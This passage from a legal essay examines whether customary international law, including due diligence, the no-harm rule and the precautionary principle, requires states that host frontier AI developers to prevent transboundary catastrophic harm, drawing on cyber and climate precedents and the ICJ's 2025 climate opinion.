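If a claimant must show state practice and opinio juris specific to AI, the claim fails for now, because governments have said very little about the duty to prevent transboundary harm in their many statements on AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI affirming that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life of such systems, a phrase that leaves open which matters those are. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A state can refuse new institutions, as he did, without denying its existing duties.

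China, by contrast, became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international institution for AI in July 2025, according to an essay on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog. At their summit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies, which Lee regards as perhaps the least that rival governments can agree on. The hotline looks like relevant practice, because a state that warns others of danger is doing part of what a duty of prevention would require. But there is no sign of opinio juris, because Lee describes the hotline as an emergency safeguard, not as something either government thought it owed the other.

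Scholars have said more than governments. Coco and Dias (2023), in *Handle with Care*, wrote about due diligence obligations in the use of AI as early as July 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. A Just Security essay on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, argues that states must exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy such agents on their territory. This duty would cover malfunction and misuse, and would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as other states. The essay says only that international law "arguably" imposes the duty, which is about right while governments have not taken a position.

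The claim about evidence therefore depends on whether applying existing rules to AI requires state practice specific to AI. States and courts have recently faced the same question over cyber operations and climate change, and they reached different results in the two cases.

### Cyber operations

In 2015 a group of governmental experts at the UN agreed on norms for the use of computer networks. One norm is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The wording follows *Corfu Channel* closely, except that the experts wrote "should" and described the norms as voluntary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which independent experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, uses "must" instead. Its Rule 6 treats due diligence as binding law where a cyber operation affects another state's rights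 and has serious adverse consequences for that state.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation. France and the Netherlands in 2019, then Germany and Japan in 2021, published positions that treat it as one. The African Union and the European Union did the same in common positions in 2024. Britain disagreed in 2021, reasoning that states had called the norm non-binding, so there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. New Zealand had said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced a cyber-specific obligation existed. Israel's deputy attorney general said the same year that he saw voluntary cooperation but no widespread practice that states followed because they considered it law.

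The United States went further in a 2021 submission to the UN, saying it had not identified the state practice and opinio juris needed to support due diligence as a general obligation under international law. This position is hard to reconcile with *Trail Smelter*, unless the American lawyers meant to treat pollution differently from every other kind of harm. It is the most important of these statements for AI because the leading developers are based in the United States.

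Britain and New Zealand look for state practice on cyber operations in particular, while Germany and the Netherlands start from the general rule and see no reason to exempt computers from it. A sceptic can object that the German and Dutch method would automatically attach binding duties to every human activity, which is a lot to derive from one case about a minefield. But the British and New Zealand method would, by the same logic, require separate state practice for each new poison that enters a river, and nobody demands that.

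On due diligence, the rule that matters most here, the cyber talks have mainly made the disagreement clearer. UN working groups, the Tallinn experts and national statements have clarified a good deal of other law, which is why Just Security's 2024 essay presents the talks as a model for AI.

### Climate change

The climate question reached the ICJ through a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Law students started the campaign, according to Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025). On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to ask the Court what obligations states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what follows if they breach them. ICLRC's *State Positions within the ICJ Advisory Proceedings* (2025), a legal research centre's review of the arguments, counts about 130 co-sponsors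 of the request. Ninety-six states and 12 international organisations later appeared before the Court.

Participants generally agreed that customary international law contains a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, but disagreed about whether it covered the climate. ICLRC reports that those who said it did not included the United States, Britain, China, India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia, the Nordic countries and most members of OPEC. They argued that the duty had grown out of disputes between neighbouring states, in which the source and victims of the pollution were clear. Greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, come from every country and mix in the atmosphere.

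New Zealand also stressed that nobody can trace a particular set of emissions to a particular injury. Britain said the duty requires proof of specific harm to a specific state, and that scientists have no agreed method for proving such harm. China noted that much of the pollution predated any binding rule on climate change.

Most participants disagreed, including small island states, most developing countries, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union. Egypt argued that states must not harm the environment and that the climate system is part of the environment. Barbados argued that the duty extends beyond neighbouring states, as it does under the Prevention Articles. Vanuatu suspected that the large emitters wanted to exclude the duty because it would require more of them than they were doing. Some scholars had reached the majority's conclusion before the case, including Maljean-Dubois,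 who saw the no-harm principle as a helpful complement to the climate treaties.

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice sided with the majority. It recalled its 1996 statement that states must respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. It inferred that this duty "is not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" and applies to global environmental concerns. The duty therefore covers the climate system, which is an integral part of the environment. The Court also rejected the argument from diffuse causes, reasoning that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if nobody can work out each state's share.

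Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), welcomes this part of the opinion. She argues that the explicit extension matters because all of the Court's earlier judgments on the duty came from disputes about transboundary damage, and that it matters more because several states had opposed it. Brunnée is not a neutral observer, as she helps lead the Institute of International Law's work on the same duty.

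### How the Court got there

The International Court of Justice took the decisive step in a single paragraph, citing its own earlier opinion as evidence. It did not look for evidence that states limited emissions because custom required it. In the next part of the opinion, by contrast, it cited declarations, treaties and "the related practice of States" to show that the duty to cooperate in protecting the environment is customary.

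Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, says the Court deduced the duty from more general obligations that it and other courts had found in earlier cases. He does not reject the duty, but he argues that the judges struggled to give it clear content and offered no concrete way to tell whether a state has complied. He seems to think a court could use a set of indicators, such as whether a state has long-term plans and consistent policies, assesses the impact of major projects and follows relevant non-binding standards. Repeated failures would create a presumption of breach, which the state could try to rebut. But he accepts that nobody yet knows which indicators to use or how much weight to give each.

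The vagueness is probably connected to the method, because a court that deduces a rule from a wider one has no record of practice showing what states expect of one another. Judges could deduce a duty concerning AI in the same way, but it would be even vaguer, because AI lacks the decades of treaties and agreed targets that make climate duties more specific.

A sceptic might go further and say that judges, not states, have made this part of customary law. Some support for that comes from a report by the Institut de Droit International (2023), the private association behind the resolution on the high seas and other areas that belong to no state. On the duty to protect such areas, the report cites repeated affirmations by international courts but describes the endorsements in General Assembly resolutions as abstract.

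In the climate case, though, the charge is only partly fair. The proceedings produced a large record of what states believe the law to be, and most participants affirmed the duty, so the Court overrode a powerful minority rather than the general opinion of states. The objectors would also struggle to claim an exemption for themselves, since they had accepted the rule and disputed only its scope.

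### Which precedent AI resembles

In some ways, this duty is easier to apply to AI than to climate change. The strongest arguments against the climate claim were that nobody could identify the source of the harm or connect it to a victim. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and their governments know who they are. If investigators could trace a disaster to one model, the case would be more like the Trail smelter than a century of emissions from every country, so Britain and New Zealand could not simply reuse their climate arguments.

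In other respects the climate precedent fits AI badly. Hardly anyone could deny that the climate is part of the environment, so the Court needed only one further step to apply the general duty to it. AI could harm computer networks, hospitals and political institutions, which are not part of the environment. The Court could also rely on a scientific consensus, which does not exist for extreme AI risk. Nearly a hundred states had told the Court what they thought the law was, whereas most governments have not yet addressed the question for AI.

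On the present evidence, AI as a whole resembles cyber operations more than climate change. AI and cyber operations both involve software, and the harm often depends on a third person's decision to misuse it. In both fields, a claimant will usually have to rely on the *Corfu Channel* rule, which requires knowledge, and the American government doubts that any such general obligation exists. The main exception is an engineered pathogen. Because it spreads physically, the environmental rule and the climate opinion are much closer analogies than the dispute over hacking.

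The climate opinion may matter most as a guide to method. If the ICJ were asked about AI, its 2025 reasoning suggests it would probably start with the general duty and ask whether the new danger falls within it, rather than first search for state practice on AI. States disagree about the rule itself when the case concerns computers, but not when it concerns disease, fire or poisoned water, so a host state would try to present an AI case as one about computers, and a threatened state would present it as one about those older dangers.

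### Whether calls for a treaty show a gap

The diplomatic version of the objection remains to be answered. It holds that nobody would ask for new AI rules if the law already obliged states to act, and proposals for such rules have multiplied. The Völkerrechtsblog essay on China's proposal argues that there is a governance gap and calls for an institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states created when nuclear technology outgrew national regulation. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency.

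The climate case answers part of this question. Saudi Arabia argued that the climate treaties were the only source of states' obligations on climate change. Other governments made the weaker claim that customary law could not add burdens beyond what those treaties require. Both arguments relied on *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule sometimes takes precedence over a general one. The International Court of Justice held that the principle excludes a general rule only where the two rules actually conflict or where states meant one to replace the other, and it found neither. Decades of detailed climate treaties did not displace the customary duty, so proposals for an AI treaty can hardly do so.

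A state may also support the proposals while believing that it already has a general duty, because it wants inspectors, shared tests and agreed thresholds, which customary law cannot provide. However, when governments deliberately write "should" and call a norm voluntary, as they did for cyber operations, their wording is evidence that they did not regard it as binding. Voluntary commitments on AI can be read the same way. They do not cancel an existing duty, but a lawyer cannot use them to prove opinio juris.

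A better argument for a treaty than the supposed gap in the law is that states have no agreed benchmark for due diligence on AI. In the climate proceedings, as ICLRC records, the United States argued that where states have almost universally agreed on an approach to a problem, due diligence should require no more than that approach. The Court did not accept that complying with the climate treaties automatically satisfies customary law, but according to Mayer it did hold that full compliance in good faith suggests substantial compliance with the customary duties. The treaties therefore give judges and governments a benchmark. A regulator trying to comply with the general duty on AI would find no agreed list of dangerous capabilities and no agreed level of testing.

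Even so, a treaty on AI as a whole may be the wrong remedy. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) doubts whether states could or should regulate something so widespread through one regime, and recommends narrower agreements on problems such as autonomous weapons. Politics is another obstacle. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of the US and China agreeing to anything like arms control for powerful models, because China would regard it as containment. Just Security's essay adds that states eager for consensus might weaken the standards they already have.

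Even a successful treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies would have the most to lose by joining. The United States has decided to leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but, as Foster points out, its customary duties in that area will survive the withdrawal. If a major AI power refused to sign an AI treaty, other states would likewise have to rely on customary law, and it is uncertain what that law requires.

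## How likely and how well proven a risk must be

A government could accept that the duty to prevent transboundary harm applies to AI but deny that it has to act, arguing that nobody has shown the danger is real. This is an objection to the fourth premise of the main argument, that extreme AI risk is well enough established to trigger the duty. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, and states have no duty to guard against every imaginable danger.

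States must act before any harm occurs, because their duty to prevent harm depends on the risk of it. The ICJ's river judgments had left some doubt about this. The Court found breaches of procedural duties where nobody had proved harm, but it seemed to treat the duty of prevention as breached only once harm occurred. Brunnée, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, thinks the 2025 climate opinion removed the doubt, because the Court stated that a failure to protect the climate system may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm.

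### Probability and magnitude

Article 2(a) of the Prevention Articles covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission defined risk and harm together because the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's probability and the damage it would do. Activities that fall between the two cases in Article 2(a) can also qualify, but an activity with a very low probability of causing harm that is no more than significant does not. The Commission feared that without some such limit, states would have to take preventive measures against virtually any activity.

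The International Court of Justice used a similar test in 2025, combining the probability or foreseeability of harm with its severity. It added that the more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. Severity therefore affects both whether a state has a duty and how much care it must take.

Neither body gave any figures, and the Articles do not define "low" or "disastrous". Multiplying probability by harm is the simplest way to see how a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a large chance of a modest one, though the Commission did not tell states to do this.

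Suppose a state hosts a chemical plant on a border river and an AI project. The plant has a 30% chance, over its lifetime, of a spill that does $50 million of damage downstream. The AI project has a 0.1% chance of causing 100 million deaths abroad. These figures are invented.

| Activity (invented figures) | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 30% | $50 million of damage | $15 million |
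| AI project, best guess | 0.1% | 100 million deaths | 100,000 deaths |
| AI project, if the guess is 100 times too high | 0.001% | 100 million deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| AI project, if the guess is 100 times too low | 10% | 100 million deaths | 10 million deaths |

Using the best guess of its probability, the AI project has a greater expected loss than the plant unless a human life is valued at less than $150. If the probability is known only to within a factor of a hundred, the project's expected loss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million deaths. Even 1,000 deaths would exceed the plant's expected damage unless a life is valued at less than $15,000. The uncertainty therefore makes little difference to which activity is more dangerous.

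How much the state should do depends heavily on which estimate it uses. A safety measure that removed the whole danger but caused 5,000 deaths in some other way would be clearly worth taking at the highest estimate but not at the lowest. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem. If the three estimates get equal weight, the average probability is about 3.4% and the expected loss about 3.4 million deaths, but about 99% of that loss comes from the most pessimistic estimate.

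The comparison also needs a lower limit on the probability. If it could be as low as one in ten billion, the expected loss could be as low as a hundredth of one death, and the chemical plant would then be the greater danger.

### Risk, uncertainty and speculation

The example groups together situations that the law treats differently. In cases of *risk*, the odds are known at least roughly. Engineers can give a defensible estimate of the odds of an accident at the chemical plant because they have long records of leaking valves and failing tanks. In cases of *uncertainty*, there is evidence of danger and some explanation of how the harm would happen, but nobody can give reliable odds. In cases of *speculation*, the harm is conceivable, but there is no such evidence.

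Article 2(a) works best for risk, because a state that applies it needs some idea of the probability of harm. The precautionary principle was designed for uncertainty. Neither helps a threatened state much when the danger is speculative. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether its dangers count as risk, uncertainty or speculation, and the answer may differ for a cyber attack, an engineered virus and a loss of control.

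### What a state should have known

The International Law Commission treats risk objectively, as the possible harm that a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen at the time. A host state therefore cannot escape the duty just because its own officials thought an AI system harmless when informed observers expected it to kill people. But if a system kills people in a way that no informed observer could have expected, the deaths do not prove that the activity was risky.

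States also have to reassess risk as circumstances and knowledge change. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, so that operating it becomes a risky activity. New scientific knowledge can have the same effect by revealing an existing weakness. This fits AI models well, since researchers may discover what a model can do only after its release, and a government may then have to reconsider a model it was right to regard as safe.

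States do not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and the Commission requires that the degree of harm be foreseeable too. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, this requirement would be met only if the government knew, or should have known, that the activity carried a risk of harm on that scale. Foreseeing that the model might help a few fraudsters would not be enough, but the government would not have to foresee the particular virus or the people who made it.

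Under the Commission's commentary, states must take appropriate measures to identify risky activities, and must keep doing so. Otherwise, a state could escape the "should have known" standard by not investigating. The International Court of Justice similarly held that states must actively pursue the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025), a commentary on the climate opinion, emphasises that this is not a passive obligation. The Court made an allowance for states that lack the means to obtain such information or act on it, but the United States and China could hardly claim that allowance for AI.

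This objective test applies under the Prevention Articles and the environmental rule. General warnings about AI would count for much less under the *Corfu Channel* rule, which requires actual knowledge.

### The precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration calls on states to apply the precautionary approach widely, as far as their means allow. Where a threatened harm is serious or irreversible, states may not cite gaps in the scientific evidence as grounds for delaying cost-effective action against environmental degradation.

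The precautionary principle, as worded, requires less than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delay, but does not specify which measures a state must adopt or require it to ban anything. The measures must be cost-effective, so a government can reject a precaution that achieves little at great expense. The principle also applies only where there is a threat of environmental damage, a limit that causes the same difficulty for AI as it does in the environmental rule.

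Other versions of the precautionary principle are stronger. The ministers who adopted the Bergen Declaration in 1990 used almost the same sentence without the words "cost-effective". In their article on AI, Druzin and colleagues describe the principle as calling for "extreme caution" where an innovation might do serious harm and the probability is unclear. Vecchione's *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* cites one scholar who found fourteen interpretations of the principle and another who found nineteen. A claimant who invokes the principle therefore has to say which version they claim is law.

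### Whether precaution is binding

In some fields the precautionary principle is plainly a treaty rule. The UN climate convention contains a version of it, as do an African convention on hazardous waste and the treaties of the European Union. These provisions bind the parties on the subjects they cover, and none was written for AI. For states and subjects outside such treaties, the principle is binding only if it is custom or a general principle of law. Otherwise it is an approach that governments may choose to follow.

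In the *Hormones* dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules on food safety require a scientific basis for such bans. The Community argued that precaution was a general customary rule, or at least a general principle of law, and that the WTO should interpret its rules accordingly (Prevost 2005). In 1998 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, declined to decide the point and described the debate as unsettled. In 2006 a WTO panel also declined to decide it in the *Biotech* dispute over genetically modified products, noting that no international court had authoritatively decided in the principle's favour.

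Peck takes the two disputes to show that vaguely invoking the precautionary principle cannot justify a trade restriction that has no risk assessment behind it. This is a fair warning against basing a legal claim about AI on the word "precaution" alone. But in *Hormones* the Appellate Body also accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected scientists. That could give some support to a government that restricted AI models on the advice of such a minority.

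The WTO was deciding whether a government may take precautions, but the argument about AI depends on a rule that requires them. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, came much closer to such a rule. The International Seabed Authority had asked what obligations states have when they sponsor companies that mine the deep seabed. The situation resembles AI in one respect, since a private company does the dangerous work and a state answers for how well it supervises the company.

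In paragraph 131 the Chamber held that precaution is an integral part of a sponsoring state's due diligence. A state fails in that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Chamber considered that this applies even outside the scope of the mining regulations that mention precaution. The Chamber also saw a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, but it did not go as far as the European Community, which had claimed that the approach already was.

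In paragraph 294 of the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice adopted the Chamber's reasoning and applied it to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds every state. The Court treated precaution as one of the guiding principles for interpreting other rules and did not declare it a customary rule. It avoided choosing between "approach" and "principle" by writing "precautionary approach or principle" throughout. A state can therefore breach the duty of prevention by ignoring plausible signs of danger, but failing to follow the precautionary principle is not a separate breach.

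If a state threatened by AI can bring its claim under the environmental duty, it no longer has to win the argument over the precautionary principle's legal status. Otherwise, precaution may not apply. The *Corfu Channel* rule depends on what a state knew, and it would be odd to hold that a state knew something because it could not rule it out. Druzin and colleagues instead treat precaution as a general principle and attach it to the right to life, but neither the WTO bodies nor the ICJ has endorsed it as a general principle.

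Another reason for caution about paragraph 294 is that the Court regarded the risk to the climate as indisputably established, so it did not need to rely on precaution to find that states had duties. The ICJ has not yet ruled against a state for ignoring a danger that scientists still disputed.

### Objections to precaution

Critics complain that precaution gives no guidance because every policy carries some risk. A government that restricts AI may leave hospitals without better defences against hackers, or may let a less careful rival take the lead. If uncertainty about a danger is no reason to postpone action, a government seems to be required both to restrict AI and not to restrict it.

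The objection works against the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, which require governments to avoid any activity that might do serious harm. It works less well against the Rio version, which lets governments compare the alternatives. The ICJ applied the same caution to remedies in its climate opinion, where it expected states to be prudent in using technologies that pose further risks. Many precautions against AI create few new dangers. For example, testing whether a model can help build weapons does not weaken a hospital's defences, though a general ban might.

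Forgone benefits are a harder problem, because they may include saved lives. Suppose, again with invented figures, that medicines designed with AI would save 200,000 people a year, and that a one-year pause would delay those medicines by a year but remove the danger in the earlier example. If the probability of that danger were 0.1%, the pause would lead to 200,000 deaths while preventing an expected 100,000. If it were 10%, the pause would lead to the same number of deaths while preventing an expected 10 million. A government deciding whether to pause therefore still needs some idea of the probability, but the principle exists for cases in which it has no reliable one.

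The law allows states to consider the benefits of a risky activity. Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists social, economic and technical advantages among the factors to weigh against potential harm, and Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective" measures. Supporters of precaution can add that a pause gives up more benefits than any other precaution, while a few weeks of testing might remove part of the danger and give up very little. They also point out, correctly, that a delay postpones the benefits of AI whereas human extinction would end them permanently, but this does not answer the objection that patients would die during the delay.

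The third complaint is that the precautionary principle sets no minimum for how plausible a threat must be. Anyone can describe a way for the world to end. A one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment kills all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight deaths. If that chance counts as a threat of irreversible damage, a state might have to take precautions against a danger that someone made up.

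The Seabed Disputes Chamber required plausible indications of risk, and the Commission's test refers to a properly informed observer, so fear alone meets neither standard. But nobody has said exactly what makes an indication plausible. A sensible court would probably look for a mechanism that specialists can examine, test results that support it, and concern among experts who have no stake in the answer. A scenario with none of these would be speculation, even if it involved a very large number of deaths.

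### Whether states are on notice about AI

A state is on notice of a danger once it has too much information to plead ignorance. Governments have heard the warnings about AI. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At Davos in January 2024, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of an existential threat. Britain would find it awkward to argue later that no informed observer could have been aware of the risk.

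The warnings are weaker as evidence that the danger is real. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers questioned thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of human extinction at 10% or higher, but their footnote for that figure also cites a second survey, so it is unclear which respondents gave it. Elsewhere they write that most experts who warn of extinction are expressing uncertainty, saying only that nobody can dismiss it and not that it is highly probable. The disagreement among experts recorded in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* leaves the danger similarly uncertain.

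Evidence from 2026 is more specific, and the best of it concerns cyber attacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Sceptics sometimes suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products, and a regulator can check for this by repeating a test, which it cannot do with a prediction. AI agents also carried out intrusions in 2026, which makes this danger hard to call speculative. It is less certain that the danger extends to the collapse of vital systems in several countries, since a model that can break into well-defended computers cannot necessarily cause mass death.

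The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This mixed evidence is a problem for claimants, because an engineered pathogen is the extreme harm that best fits the environmental rule. Still, the Seabed Disputes Chamber required plausible indications, not proof, and a developer's finding that its own model could help capable attackers seems to meet that standard. A host state that read the finding but did not investigate would find it hard to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

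Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. Many of the scenarios assume that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, considers them "not a viable path" to it. If he is right, systems that could permanently escape human control are probably not close. A host state could cite him in good faith. But his argument does little to show that people can't misuse existing models, and one expert's opinion is not enough to establish a danger or to reduce one that many specialists take seriously to speculation.

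On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger everyone (Associated Press, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). The briefing added little to the science, but it matters for foreseeability because the people who build the systems directly warned the main host states, the United States and China, on the record. Both states are permanent members of the Council.

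### The comparison with climate science

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had much better evidence on climate change than any court would have on extreme AI risk. It relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which states set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member countries. IPCC experts review thousands of scientific papers every five to seven years and attach a level of confidence to many of their findings. Government representatives then approve the summary line by line. The states that appeared before the Court agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science, so a government that had approved the findings could not easily dispute them.

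Governments have not approved any assessment of AI in this way. AI experts also lack a long series of measurements like the record of carbon dioxide in the air, and the systems they study change within months. A court that required equally good evidence about AI would probably not get it until after a disaster.

However, the Court did not make such evidence a condition of the duty. It held that the standard of care is stricter where generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable. Plausible indications of risk are thus enough to require states to act, and the strength of the climate evidence helps explain why they must do so much. On that reading, the disagreement about AI lowers the level of care a host state owes but does not remove the duty.

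It is still unsettled how early the duty begins, because the Court left the timing to be decided in individual cases. As the Court recounts, a world conference of climate experts stated in 1979 that it "appears plausible" that more carbon dioxide could gradually warm the lower atmosphere. By 1985 scientists from 29 countries thought greenhouse gases likely to be the most important cause of climate change over the following century, and the IPCC's first report appeared in 1990. The Court did not say at which of these dates states came under a duty to act. The evidence on loss of control over AI looks more like that of 1979 than that of 1990, since specialists can describe a mechanism but have no agreed forecast.

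## What due diligence would require of a state that hosts AI developers

A government that accepts it is on notice of a grave danger must still work out its legal duties. The fifth premise of the main argument is that due diligence requires definite measures in advance, and the sixth is that the main host states have not taken them. Judging either premise requires knowing how much care is enough.

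Due diligence is the standard of care for judging a state's efforts to prevent harm. The International Court of Justice, using the wording of its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, requires states to "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm as far as possible. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court explains that a state needs laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. The rules must cover private companies as well as public bodies.

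### A standard attached to other duties

When the UN General Assembly requested the climate opinion, it referred to "the duty of due diligence", and several governments argued that this was a duty in its own right. Voigt (2025), in *Doing the Utmost*, a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, reports that the Court disagreed. Due diligence measures how well a state performs some other duty, such as the duty to prevent harm or the duty to cooperate, so a state cannot breach it in the abstract. (The same standard also applies to much of what a state owes individuals under human rights law.)

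Due diligence determines how much a state must do about a harm that international law already covers, which limits what a claimant can argue about AI. If no rule covers a harm, as is probably true of most financial crashes, the host state owes other countries no diligence over it, however careless it has been.

Due diligence seems to apply whichever underlying rule the claimant uses. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* notes that the Court implied that due diligence is the standard for any obligation of conduct, which earlier decisions had left open. If Foster is right, claims under the *Corfu Channel* rule and the environmental rule would both raise the question of whether the state took reasonable care, although the *Corfu Channel* rule still requires knowledge.

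For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" and asked for a heightened degree of vigilance because the risk is universal, urgent and indisputably established. Extreme AI risk is arguably universal and urgent but not indisputably established, so a court could not simply apply the same standard to AI. But the Seabed Disputes Chamber held in 2011 that riskier activities require more severe diligence. Under that principle, a state that hosts the most capable AI models must take more care over them than over an ordinary factory, even if the standard for AI is lower than the one for climate change.

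### The reasonable state

In *Due Diligence in International Law*, Besson (2023) divides the test into two steps. The first sets a minimum for every state, based on what a reasonable state would have done. The International Law Commission's commentary, which she quotes, refers to the care expected of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activities in question. The second step adjusts the standard to the particular state and danger.

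She also distinguishes modern due diligence from an older standard, borrowed from Roman law, under which a state only had to protect foreigners as carefully as it protected itself. The older standard would favour a state that hosts AI developers. Its own citizens would be among the victims of a pandemic or a loss of control, so it could argue that it had exposed foreigners to no more danger than its own people. This is no defence under the modern standard, because a state that takes such risks with its own population can still fall below the minimum level of care.

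Due diligence also has an upper limit: it must not place a disproportionate burden on a state, and it must leave room for the state's other obligations. Besson warns against turning this limit into a calculation of costs and benefits, because judges would then stop asking governments to give reasons for what they did. The warning is useful for AI because estimates of the danger vary so much that a government could choose the figure that suits its policy. Still, the International Court of Justice accepts that the cost of a technology may be crucial to what a state can reasonably do, though it expects states to use readily available technology where it can deal with the risk.

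### What raises or lowers the standard

Besson identifies five due diligence factors that depend on the state or the danger: knowledge, capacity, control over the source of harm, the degree of risk and the gravity of the possible harm. She adds a sixth, the vulnerability of those at risk, which courts have used mostly in human rights cases. The factors apply differently to the United States, China and a small state that only uses foreign models.

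The more a state knew or should have known about a risk, the more vigilant it must be. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The US government also has its companies' published test results, including OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability. If a Chinese developer publishes less, the Chinese government can require it to hand over its results, so China could not easily claim ignorance. A small state has to rely on what others publish, unless a host state warns it directly.

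The small state differs from the other two even more clearly in capacity. The United States and China have the money, specialists and administrative capacity to examine advanced models. A poor country with no AI laboratory can't evaluate a model that a foreign company keeps on its own servers, and nobody could reasonably blame it for not trying. But it still has to do what it can. Voigt quotes the Court as saying that limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption" from the duty.

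A state has the strongest control over what happens on its own territory. Besson notes that control through a company's nationality is of a different degree. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the United States would owe some diligence as the company's home state, but the country hosting the data centre could also shut off the power or send inspectors. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models (the numerical values that make a trained model work), which complicates China's position. Once anyone can download the weights, neither the company nor the Chinese government can withdraw them, so precautions have to come before publication. The same applies to American companies that publish weights. A small state controls the laboratories and computers on its own territory, even though it has no control over how foreign companies train models elsewhere.

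The last two factors, the degree of risk and the gravity of the harm, depend mainly on the activity. Both are the same for an American model and a Chinese model that are equally capable and equally well protected, so their host states cannot justify unequal care by their different political systems. A disaster is unlikely to begin in the small state, but the harm could be just as grave if it did, because a virus made in a small country can spread as far as one made in a large one. It would therefore be reasonable to expect such a state to supervise its biological laboratories and act on warnings about dangerous orders of genetic material, but not to test foreign models itself.

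### What the Prevention Articles would mean for AI

These factors show which states owe more care but not which steps to take. Articles 3 to 17 of the Prevention Articles are more specific. In the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, Articles 4 and 5 require the states concerned to cooperate in good faith and to pass the necessary laws, including laws that set up "suitable monitoring mechanisms". The later articles are more detailed.

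The Articles do not mention AI, and no court has applied them to it. Each measure in the right-hand column below is an inference from the article beside it and has no authority of its own. "Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time.

| Article | Duty | Inferred measure for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Authorise the activity, and any major change to it, in advance; review activities already under way; act if the operator breaks the terms | A licence for the largest training runs and for releasing the resulting models, with a power to suspend it |
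| 7 | Base the decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad | Tests for help with biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control |
| 8, 9 | Notify states likely to be affected, send them the technical information and consult them on request | A summary of the tests for other governments before release, and talks about safeguards |
| 11 | Explain to a state that asks why it received no notice; where appropriate, suspend the activity during consultations | A written answer to a worried government, and perhaps a short delay in release |
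| 12 | Exchange information while the activity continues | Reports on newly discovered capabilities and on serious misuse |
| 13 | Inform the public at risk and seek its views | A published safety assessment, open to comment |
| 15 | Give foreigners equal access to legal procedures | The same right for foreign victims to sue as for local ones |
| 16 | Prepare for emergencies | Rehearsed plans to cut off a model, secure its weights and restore damaged services |
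| 17 | Notify affected states of an emergency without delay | Immediate incident reports to those states |

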